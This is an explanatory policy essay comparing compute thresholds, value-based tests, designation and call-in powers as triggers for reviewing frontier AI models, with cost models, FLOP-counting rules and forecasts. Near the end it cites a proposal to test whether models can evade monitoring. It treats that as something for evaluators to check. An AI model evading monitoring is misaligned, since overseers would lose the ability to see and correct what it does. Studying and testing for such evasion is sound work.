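# Fixed Thresholds and Call-in Powers as Triggers for Reviewing Frontier AI

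## What a review trigger is and how the main kinds differ

A review trigger is the condition in a law that subjects a firm, product or deal to a duty or a review. Competition authorities use triggers to decide which mergers to examine before the companies combine, and financial regulators use them to decide which institutions need stricter supervision. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have also been writing triggers for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that rank among the most capable of their time. No authority could examine every AI model, so these laws need a way to pick out the few that deserve attention.

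The label "frontier model" is too vague to serve as a review trigger. The paper *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the phrase has no self-evident meaning. If a law left it undefined, some firms would do more than the law requires out of caution, while others would mistakenly do too little and be punished.

Policymakers choose the duties that follow a trigger separately from the trigger itself. Those duties may be as light as filing a report or as heavy as waiting for a permit. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, collects examples of similar compute thresholds that lead to very different duties. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required reporting above its threshold. A framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran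 and King would have used a similar threshold to require notice, evaluation and a licence before deployment.

A drafter can therefore change the trigger without changing the duties, though it would be unwise to set either without considering the other. Catching a harmless model by mistake places a small burden on the developer if it only has to fill in a form, but a large one if the law imposes a standstill, which is a ban on releasing the model while the review is open. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise lawmakers to decide what outcome they want before choosing a threshold.

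### Four kinds of trigger

Building law offers a homely example of each kind.

A **fixed threshold** is a number set in advance, and a firm can check for itself whether it has crossed it. For example, a town might require a fire-safety review of every residential block above a certain height, and any owner can measure the building to find out whether the rule applies. For AI, the number is usually the amount of computation used to train the model.

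A **value-based test** is a trigger set as an amount of money. The same town might require a permit for any renovation that costs more than a certain sum. Most value-based tests are also fixed in advance, but cost is harder to measure than height because prices change and two accountants can value the same job differently. For AI, the sum may be the price of a deal, a developer's revenue or its spending on development.

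**Designation** is a formal decision that a named firm or model falls within a regime. Similarly, the owner of a house needs consent to alter it only after a heritage office has listed that particular house. The listing leaves no doubt about the house's status.

A **call-in power** lets an authority review a case that no fixed threshold required anyone to report. In England, for example, a government minister can take over a planning application that the local council would normally decide. The minister leaves most applications to the council, but applicants can't be sure beforehand that theirs will be one of them.

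Some laws combine fixed thresholds with call-in powers. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than a set amount of compute is presumed to be high-impact, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Crossing the threshold is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Under the American executive order, by contrast, crossing the interim threshold was both necessary and sufficient.

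### Two meanings of ex ante and ex post

Writers on regulation use the Latin tags ex ante ("beforehand") and ex post ("afterwards") for two different things. One is the timing of the criterion. Either the law settles what counts before the firm acts, or the authority decides case by case once it sees what the firm has done or plans. The other is the timing of the intervention, before harm or after it. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) has the second sense in view when it contrasts ex ante risk regulation with ex post litigation. The two timings can combine in any way:

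| | The state steps in before harm | The state steps in after harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Criterion settled in advance** | Compulsory notice of any model above a set amount of training compute | A fixed penalty for any oil spill above a set volume |
| **Criterion settled case by case** | Call-in of a planned merger or model release | A negligence suit |

An authority can use a discretionary power early, as the lower left cell shows. It can call in a merger before the parties close it, or a model before the developer releases it, but the firm cannot tell in advance whether the call will come. Designation fits partly in both rows, because the authority picks the firm case by case but the firm then operates under duties it already knows.

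Review triggers differ in when their criterion is set, either beforehand (ex ante) or afterwards (ex post).

### Who pays for giving the law its content

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards solely by when their content is decided. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule because lawmakers set the limit before anyone drives. "Do not drive at an excessive speed" is a standard because a court decides what counts as excessive after somebody has driven. In either case, somebody has to work out which speeds are dangerous. In his analysis, lawmakers who write a rule do that work once, at the start, and drivers can then easily look up the answer. Lawmakers who write a standard save themselves the effort, but each driver has to guess, perhaps with paid advice, and the court has to do the research in every case that reaches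 it.

The choice between a fixed threshold and a call-in power depends heavily on how often the law will apply. A speed limit governs millions of journeys, so even expensive research into the right number is worthwhile. Few firms train frontier models, so the cost of finding a good threshold is spread over few cases, and the authority has to repeat the research whenever training methods improve. Both points favour a standard, and so a call-in power. However, every developer that fears a call-in has to pay for advice, including the many that are never called in.

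Kaplow also separates timing from detail, and restates the point in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). Critics often complain that rules are over-inclusive, catching cases that need no review, or under-inclusive, missing cases that do. Often they are comparing a crude rule with a refined standard, and a refined rule may fix the same fault without giving anyone discretion. The final version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, paired its compute threshold with a training cost above $100 million, so that it would not cover cheap models once computation became cheaper. The cost condition made the trigger more detailed, but it was still a rule. Standards can be detailed too. The AI Act, for example, requires the Commission to weigh seven listed criteria before it designates a model.

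### Stepping in before harm or paying for it afterwards

The legal economist Steven Shavell compared regulation, which intervenes before harm occurs, with liability, which intervenes afterward. His paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984) names four factors for choosing between them: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

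A companion paper turns the argument into a model. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a firm spends an amount x on care, and care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants the smallest total of x + p(x)h. A firm that faces only liability minimises something else:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that somebody sues and y is the firm's assets. In a made-up example, an accident would do $100 billion of harm, the firm has $10 billion in assets, and the chance of a suit is one half. The firm then expects an accident to cost it $5 billion, a twentieth of the harm, so it takes too little care.

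Regulation avoids this problem because a firm must meet the standard of care before it may operate. But the regulator in Shavell's model knows only how risk varies across firms, not how much risk each one poses. It therefore has to set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Regulation works better than liability when lawsuits are unlikely, when firms own little compared with the harm they could do, or when firms pose similar risks. In intermediate cases, Shavell finds it best to use both, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need, because liability leads the riskier firms to do more than the standard requires.

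Large-scale harm from AI seems to justify early intervention, because the damage could exceed any developer's assets and victims might struggle to trace it to a source. But the regulator lacks information about individual firms. A trigger eases that problem by sorting firms roughly, so that heavier duties fall on those likely to pose more risk. A call-in power can sort them more finely if the authority funds the necessary investigations.

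### A small cost model

A drafter can put most of these considerations into one sum:

expected cost = (needless reviews × cost per review) + (missed cases × expected harm per missed case) + cost of watching the market

A trigger that covers too many cases leads to needless reviews, while one that covers too few misses cases that should be reviewed. Watching the market for cases that nobody has notified requires paid staff.

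All the numbers in this example are invented. Developers release 40 models a year, and 5 of them warrant a review. A needless review costs $3 million, including both sides' time and the delay, and failing to review a model that warrants it causes $20 million of harm on average. Under a fixed threshold, developers notify the authority of 20 models, including 4 of the 5 that warrant a review. Under a call-in power, the authority opens 5 reviews, which cover 3 of the 5 models that warrant one.

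| | Fixed threshold | Call-in power |
|---|---|---|
| Needless reviews | 16 × $3m = $48m | 2 × $3m = $6m |
| Missed cases | 1 × $20m = $20m | 2 × $20m = $40m |
| Watching the market | $2m | $12m |
| **Total** | **$70m** | **$58m** |

The call-in power is $12 million cheaper, but small changes in the assumptions would reverse that. With everything else unchanged, the threshold becomes cheaper if the harm per missed case rises above $32 million, if the authority has to spend more than $24 million on monitoring the market, or if a needless review costs less than about $2.1 million. A threshold is therefore the better choice when review imposes a light duty, such as filing a form, and a call-in power is better when it imposes a long standstill.

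Greater harm per missed case favours the design that misses fewer cases, but which design that is can change. At $50 million per missed case, the threshold costs $100 million and the call-in power $118 million. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, the threshold might catch only 2 of the 5 while developers still notified 20 models. The threshold's cost would then rise to $206 million, and the call-in power would again be far cheaper. With catastrophic risks, the harm may be so large that the other two terms barely affect the total, and harm is also the least understood input.

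The sum is crude because it leaves out the research behind the threshold and the burden on firms that cannot tell whether they will be called in. It also assumes that a review prevents the harm and that the number of missed cases is fixed, when firms may change how they operate to stay outside a trigger.

### Why AI laws count computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one calculation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed. A developer can calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and the training time in seconds. For example,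 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second will perform about 3 × 10^25 over 90 days.

Compute became the usual measure largely because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's error in predicting unseen data falls in a regular way as computation, data and model size increase together. Compute is also practical to use because all training requires it and developers can estimate the amount before training starts, when there is no model to test. Others can verify the amount later. Frontier amounts cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

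Compute is nonetheless an imperfect proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their performance jumped. Small tools can also be dangerous. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design program, to look for toxic molecules instead, it found tens of thousands in under six hours.

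There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data, whereas the AI Act also includes later steps such as fine-tuning. Many of these later steps improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and a few as much as a twentyfold increase.

Better algorithms weaken a fixed compute threshold more than anything else does, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research estimating that these improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. They now affect the thresholds set in statutes. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed in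 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. McCandlish said that a threshold at that level, taken alone, could miss capable models.

Other measures have gaps too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories pace themselves by pretraining loss, a model's prediction error after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but notes that this loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using a compute number as a first filter that leads to closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating the number. Bommasani and colleagues would go further by letting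 policymakers replace the metric.

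## Setting a fixed threshold for AI models

A drafter who chooses a fixed threshold has to decide what to measure, where to set the number and how to keep it current. Keeping it current is the hardest, because a number that picks out the right models when a law passes can later include ordinary models and miss powerful ones. Developers use more compute every year, so even ordinary models start to exceed the threshold. Their methods also improve, so they can train powerful models with too little compute to reach it.

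### What to measure

SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, requires the state's technology department to review the law's definitions every year. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, as well as input from academics, industry and the open-source community. It must also consider whether a developer can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will apply, how complicated the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result. Drafters can ask these last three questions about any measure they are considering for a fixed threshold.

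Training compute does well on the first two, because developers can estimate it before training starts. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development, adds that the figures are comparable across organisations. They are harder for outsiders to verify, because the big laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 notes, and outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's.

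Pretraining loss, which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed as a measure for pacing AI development, works less well as a threshold. A loss figure means little without the text the developer measured it on. According to a Chinese account of the debate, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for its first Claude model to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. OpenAI, which measured on its own code, reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures aren't comparable, so a statute would need a common test text, and somebody would have to keep it out of the training data.

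Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. Kaplan compares it with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. The gains in o1 and o3 came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not reflect. Kaplan adds that a developer could make its loss look worse, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, and lose almost nothing by it, because customers do not pay for a low loss. Kaplan is writing about limits that laboratories adopt voluntarily, but a statutory trigger backed by penalties would create the same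 incentive.

A capability score comes closest to what lawmakers care about. Kaplan also thinks it is harder to manipulate, because a developer that wanted a lower score would have to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors. But developers can't test a model before training it, so they could not know in advance whether the law would apply. Scores also depend on how the tester sets a model up. For example, Anthropic ran its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at the settings available to the public. Epoch AI and its co-authors also note that o3 does much better on some tests when it can use tools, with no extra training.

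Because of these weaknesses, compute is usually the first choice for a threshold. Third Way's *What are frontier AI models* calls it the most common way for laws to define frontier models.

### The numbers in law

| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | above 10^25 FLOP | In force, as a rebuttable presumption |
| California, SB 53 | above 10^26 | In force |
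| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | above 10^26 | Enacted |
| South Korea, decree under the AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more | In force |
| Draft US federal bill | above 10^25 | Circulating in Congress |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | above 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | 10^26 or more | Withdrawn in 2025 |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, compares it with California's and New York's laws and groups all three as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

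The American figure of 10^26 began with the executive order. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above that level was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, sixteen months after President Biden signed the order. The threshold was therefore a forecast of the level the next generation of models would reach. State legislators copied it as developers were starting to reach it.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier AI frameworks have converged on how to govern developers but still differ on which developers to govern, including how large a model must be to qualify. The tenfold gap between the EU's and California's compute thresholds matters less when compute per model is growing several-fold a year, as it has been, because a developer can go from the lower threshold to the higher one in about eighteen months.

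Crossing the European threshold also creates a rebuttable presumption, so the model falls within the regime unless the developer proves that it does not belong there. California's law allows no such rebuttal, and a model above the 10^26 threshold is a frontier model even if it is harmless. But California reserves the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Counting the operations

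For most language models, a developer can estimate the compute of pre-training from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

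Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Llama 3.1 is therefore almost four times over the European threshold and well under the Californian one.

The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in a "mixture of experts" model is a fraction of the total. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the smaller figure gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the European threshold. Using the larger one by mistake would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. A law or its guidance should specify which parameters count.

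The formula also covers pre-training alone. That was good enough when European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Since then developers have put much more compute into reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through problems in steps. Epoch AI estimates that compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, against four- or fivefold a year for pre-training. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at a tenth of pre-training would catch up in roughly five months. Such growth can't last long, because it would soon use up every chip a laboratory owns, but a rule that counts only pre-training would already miss a large share of training compute.

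California's definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. It does not mention the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. The European count includes this compute, while the American executive order left it out. Generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training budget for phi-4, a Microsoft model, though Epoch AI describes that as an extreme case.

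Whether a model crosses the European threshold can depend on which compute is counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer uses 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data. Pre-training and reinforcement learning together come to 9 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. Including the synthetic data brings the total for the same model to 1.1 × 10^25, which is over it.

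Counting all compute would be difficult because it is hard to say where training ends. Developers may generate millions of responses to train separate reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI says that current legal counts exclude this work. The makers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to generate practice environments with tasks, tools and marking schemes. Laboratories also use models to filter and grade their data, and they train small models to imitate large ones. A legal list of all these activities would be out of date within a year or two. A general phrase such as "all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities" would last longer but would cause more argument about borderline cases.

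The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address some of this uncertainty by allowing a developer to use any estimation method it believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. That tolerance is small compared with the tenfold steps between thresholds, but it matters to a firm close to a threshold. A developer whose best estimate is 8 × 10^24 might actually be at 1.04 × 10^25, and would be wise to talk to the regulator early.

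A drafter also has to decide whose compute counts when one firm builds on another's model. If a start-up uses a trivial amount of compute to fine-tune an open model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the resulting model is over the Californian threshold. But the start-up is not a "frontier developer", because that definition covers only the compute a person has itself used or intends to use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. Either rule protects small firms that adapt large models. The California wording has the added advantage of covering developers that have only begun training, because it includes intended use.

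Even a complete count gives every operation the same weight, although some improve a model much more than others. OpenAI's o1, in its most thorough setting, scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, where GPT-4o had scored 48 per cent. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 from GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. A law could give reasoning training a heavier weight in the total, but nobody knows what the weights should be, and they would change with each new method.

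### How many models will cross the line

The threshold should depend partly on how many models the authority can handle. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various thresholds by projecting total training compute worldwide and dividing it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. They estimate that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (both 90 per cent confidence intervals). They also expect more models to pass these thresholds each year than the year before.

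On these figures, lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would only about double the number of models it catches by 2028. That is a smaller increase than one might expect from a tenfold cut, and it weakens the objection that the lower threshold would overwhelm a regulator. The number of extra firms it would catch can't be inferred from the number of extra models, because the largest laboratories each release several models a year.

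Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) looks further ahead. Its forecast starts with the largest training run in each future year, which it derives from spending on chips, how much computation a dollar buys and how long training lasts. It then spreads smaller models below that peak in the pattern seen since 2010 and counts how many land above each threshold. Because the future of AI investment is so uncertain, Epoch AI ran three scenarios:

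| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The highest forecast for 2030 is almost nine times the lowest, but even the conservative scenario, in which investment stalls after the clusters already under construction, puts dozens of models over the threshold. A threshold that caught a single model in early 2025 will catch too many for close individual review by the end of the decade, unless the authority grows with the market or somebody raises the threshold.

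Epoch AI's count includes only "notable" models, such as those with many citations or record performance, and treats all versions that a developer makes from one training run as a single model. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on it, count as one. A law that required a filing for each version would therefore produce more filings than these forecasts imply. The undercount is largest at low thresholds. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, but only 156 of them were notable.

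These forecasts may also overestimate how many models have crossed 10^26. They rest on estimates of how much compute developers used, and Anthropic has now said that outsiders' estimates of its compute were too high. Other laboratories' compute may have been overestimated too if they have been similarly efficient.

A relative threshold avoids the growing caseload. It could, for example, cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning find that this threshold would cover about 14 to 16 models a year between 2025 and 2028. In Epoch AI's median scenario, 11 models would meet it in 2030, although the other scenarios range from 3 to 56.

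A steady number of reviews would let an authority plan its staffing, but a relative threshold is harder for developers to work with because it depends on a rival's largest training run, which the rival keeps secret. The authority would have to collect the figures in confidence and publish the resulting threshold, perhaps every six months, with enough notice for firms that had already begun training. One company that trained an enormous model could also raise the threshold enough to exempt all its competitors, although their models would be as capable as before.

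### Anthropic's disclosure and the case for 10^25

On 4 December 2026, two of Anthropic's co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that this figure includes post-training. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it placed no limit on the speed of its own research.

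Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations to train and that several of its Opus models took less. If that is right, Anthropic is a frontier developer under California's law, because one model above the threshold is enough, but its smaller models would fall outside any duty that applies only to frontier models. In an example reported by IT之家, McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, outside the rules.

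Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026, it has proposed 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do and would therefore have more models between the two thresholds.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the change. In October 2026 he attacked a draft federal bill, which he says Anthropic wrote, that would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. He said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In late November he argued that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cutoff, so the rule would burden small developers and help the rich laboratories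 that can afford to comply (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure undercut the first half of that argument. Some frontier models took less than a tenth of the compute that Sacks treats as typical, so distance from 10^27 FLOP is a poor guide to whether a model is at the frontier. The worry about small developers is sounder, because compute is getting cheaper and many more firms will be able to afford a 10^25 FLOP training run by 2028 than can now. But lawmakers can exempt small firms directly, as California does for its heavier duties and as Anthropic's proposal does by covering only large developers. Raising the compute threshold for everyone would protect start-ups but also exempt the largest laboratories' efficient models.

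### How fast a threshold decays

Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned, and a simple formula shows how quickly. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a capability that needs an amount C of compute today will need C / g^t after t years. The time for the requirement to fall tenfold is

t = ln 10 / ln g

With a sixfold gain each year, t is about 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. After that time, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start takes 10^25. At the slower rate of a doubling every nine months, the same fall takes 30 months.

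Governor Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. At the sixfold rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP then would need only 10^25 by mid-January 2027. Anthropic's proposal would therefore do little more than restore the threshold to the capability level it originally marked, and by the same reasoning, the threshold would have to fall to 10^24 by spring 2028.

Using the formula to lower the threshold indefinitely would be a mistake, because at 10^24 or 10^23 the law would cover hundreds of models, many of them from universities and small firms. A capability that alarmed legislators in 2025 may also be less worrying by 2028, once it is widespread and hospitals, banks and software makers have had time to prepare for it. But it may remain just as dangerous. Instructions for making a pathogen, for example, do not become safer because more models can produce them.

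Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time therefore depends on what the lawmaker fears. The table below assumes that the largest training run starts at 10^27 FLOP and grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, the trend in Epoch AI's median scenario, while algorithms improve sixfold a year.

| Years from start | Compute needed for a capability that first took 10^26 | A tenth of the largest training run |
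|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 9.7 × 10^27 |

A lawmaker who fears a particular capability, such as help with biological weapons, should want the threshold to fall over time, while one who fears the unknown abilities of the newest and largest models should want it to rise. A threshold of 10^26 serves both purposes at the start, but the two columns differ by a factor of 28 after one year and by more than 20,000 after three. If the threshold stays fixed at 10^26, it ends up too high for the first purpose and too low for the second. Much of the disagreement over 10^25 comes from people having different purposes in mind.

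### Keeping the number current

The European Union lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. After the Commission adopts a change, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, it falls by a factor of about 2.4 during a six-month wait. A regulator could allow for that by setting the threshold slightly lower than it otherwise would.

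According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the state's SB 53 authorised the Attorney General to update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, so that the law would keep up with the technology. Legislators later replaced this power with an annual report in which the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature, according to a second Assembly analysis.

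The first report is due by 1 January 2027. If the Legislature accepted a recommendation during 2027 and the change took effect at the start of 2028, the new number would already be a year old and, at the sixfold rate, six times too high. Annual review by an adviser is therefore slower than it sounds, but it keeps an important decision with elected members and gives developers plenty of warning. The number will also matter more if the duties grow, because each needless inclusion would impose a heavier burden. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from November, announces next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

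Indexing changes the threshold by formula, without a new decision each time. A statute could cut the threshold by a set percentage every year, so developers would know the figure years ahead. But the chosen rate could be wrong. If legislators assumed a sixfold yearly gain and the true rate were a doubling every nine months, the threshold would be almost six times too low after two years. A formula tied to the largest training run avoids guessing a rate, but it relies on figures that may be secret and always raises the threshold as runs grow. Any index needs an authority with the power to suspend it when the evidence changes.

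Whoever lowers a threshold must also decide what happens to models already on sale. Applying the new duties to them immediately would punish developers for a decision that was lawful when they made it. Exempting them permanently would leave older models outside rules that cover equally capable newer ones. A transition period long enough for developers to prepare the required documents seems the obvious compromise.

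Periodically changing the number may not be enough, whatever the procedure. Epoch AI argue that this would be enough if better pre-training algorithms were the only change. Since the training process itself is changing, the law may also need to change what it counts. An updating clause should therefore cover the counting rules as well as the number, and let the authority add a capability test.

Kaplan's proposal for voluntary pacing shows what such a test might contain. It keeps pretraining loss as an early warning and adds a general capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the laboratory, with access similar to an employee's, would test models before release. In a statute, these post-training measures would suit a second stage better than the trigger, because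 they require expert judgement and a finished model.

### Compute as a first filter

Critics and defenders of compute thresholds disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Epoch AI and its co-writers devote most of their article to the faults of compute as a measure, but they do not recommend abandoning it. They think a threshold should identify which models deserve scrutiny, without predicting precisely how capable each one will be. *Training Compute Thresholds* acknowledges that some models above a threshold will be of little concern and that some below it will be dangerous, and suggests that other regulation can address some of the dangerous models below the threshold.

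A drafter could require every large developer to notify the authority of any model above 10^25 FLOP, using a short form that states the compute used and the results of a few standard tests. False alarms would impose little burden because the duty is light, and heavier duties would apply only to models whose results justified them. This low threshold is more likely to catch efficient models, while the more demanding judgements are reserved for a small group of models. It would still miss a dangerous model under 10^25 FLOP, so there is reason to keep some power to review models below the threshold.

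Kaplan's prediction is a bigger problem for this defence. Epoch AI and its co-writers expect frontier capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. If a laboratory can stay at the frontier with runs below 10^26, that expectation may no longer hold for single training runs, though it may still hold for laboratories as a whole. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A trigger based on all the compute a developer uses for research in a year would therefore catch a firm that trains efficient models with the help of thousands of experiments. Research compute would be harder to count, since the same chips often serve customers by day and run experiments at night. However, a company's accounts already separate research from the cost of serving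 customers, at least roughly, and outside auditors check them every year.

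## Using money as the test: deal value, revenue and development spending

Merger control has long relied on figures from company accounts. Most countries require firms to report a merger to regulators when their turnover (annual sales) exceeds set amounts. Auditors check turnover every year, so firms can easily tell whether the rule applies. Turnover is a fair guide to the importance of a brewery or supermarket chain, but a poor one for a young firm with millions of users and almost no sales.

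### Why merger control added deal value

In February 2014, Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion. WhatsApp had about 450 million monthly users, but its 2013 revenue was only about $10 million. The law firm Linklaters calls the deal an eye-opener for the German government, because it escaped review in most EU member states. The European Commission examined it only because the national rules of three member states covered it and Facebook asked for a single European review instead.

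Facebook bought WhatsApp for more than 1,800 times its annual sales. A buyer that pays so much may expect the target to grow quickly, or it may want to remove a future rival, in what competition lawyers call a "killer acquisition". Tzanaki (2024) explains in *Illumina's Light on Article 22 EUMR* that the targets in such deals often have a high value but little or no turnover, so they fall below the EU's thresholds, which are still based only on turnover.

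Germany and Austria added tests based on deal value in 2017, and India followed in September 2024.

| | Germany | Austria | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal value | above €400 million | above €200 million | above 20 billion rupees (about $240 million) |
| Turnover also required | above €500 million worldwide for all parties together, and above €50 million in Germany for one of them | above €300 million worldwide and €15 million in Austria for all parties together | none |
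| Target's local activity | "significant" | "significant" | "substantial", mostly defined as 10 per cent of its worldwide business |

The German drafters had little evidence for choosing an amount. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2016), they acknowledged that no official statistics existed, because firms treated purchase prices as business secrets. In their research, they found only one German deal worth €350 million or more in 2015. The test now covers about 30 deals a year, partly because it also applies to foreign targets active in Germany.

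### Working out the price

Under German law, a deal's value includes everything the buyer gives for the target, including any debts it takes over. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017), conditional bonuses and payments for a promise not to compete also count. Suppose a buyer pays €340 million in cash, takes over €25 million of debt, promises the founders a conditional bonus valued at €30 million and pays them €10 million not to compete. The cash price is well below the threshold, but the deal is worth €405 million, so the parties must notify it if it meets the other conditions.

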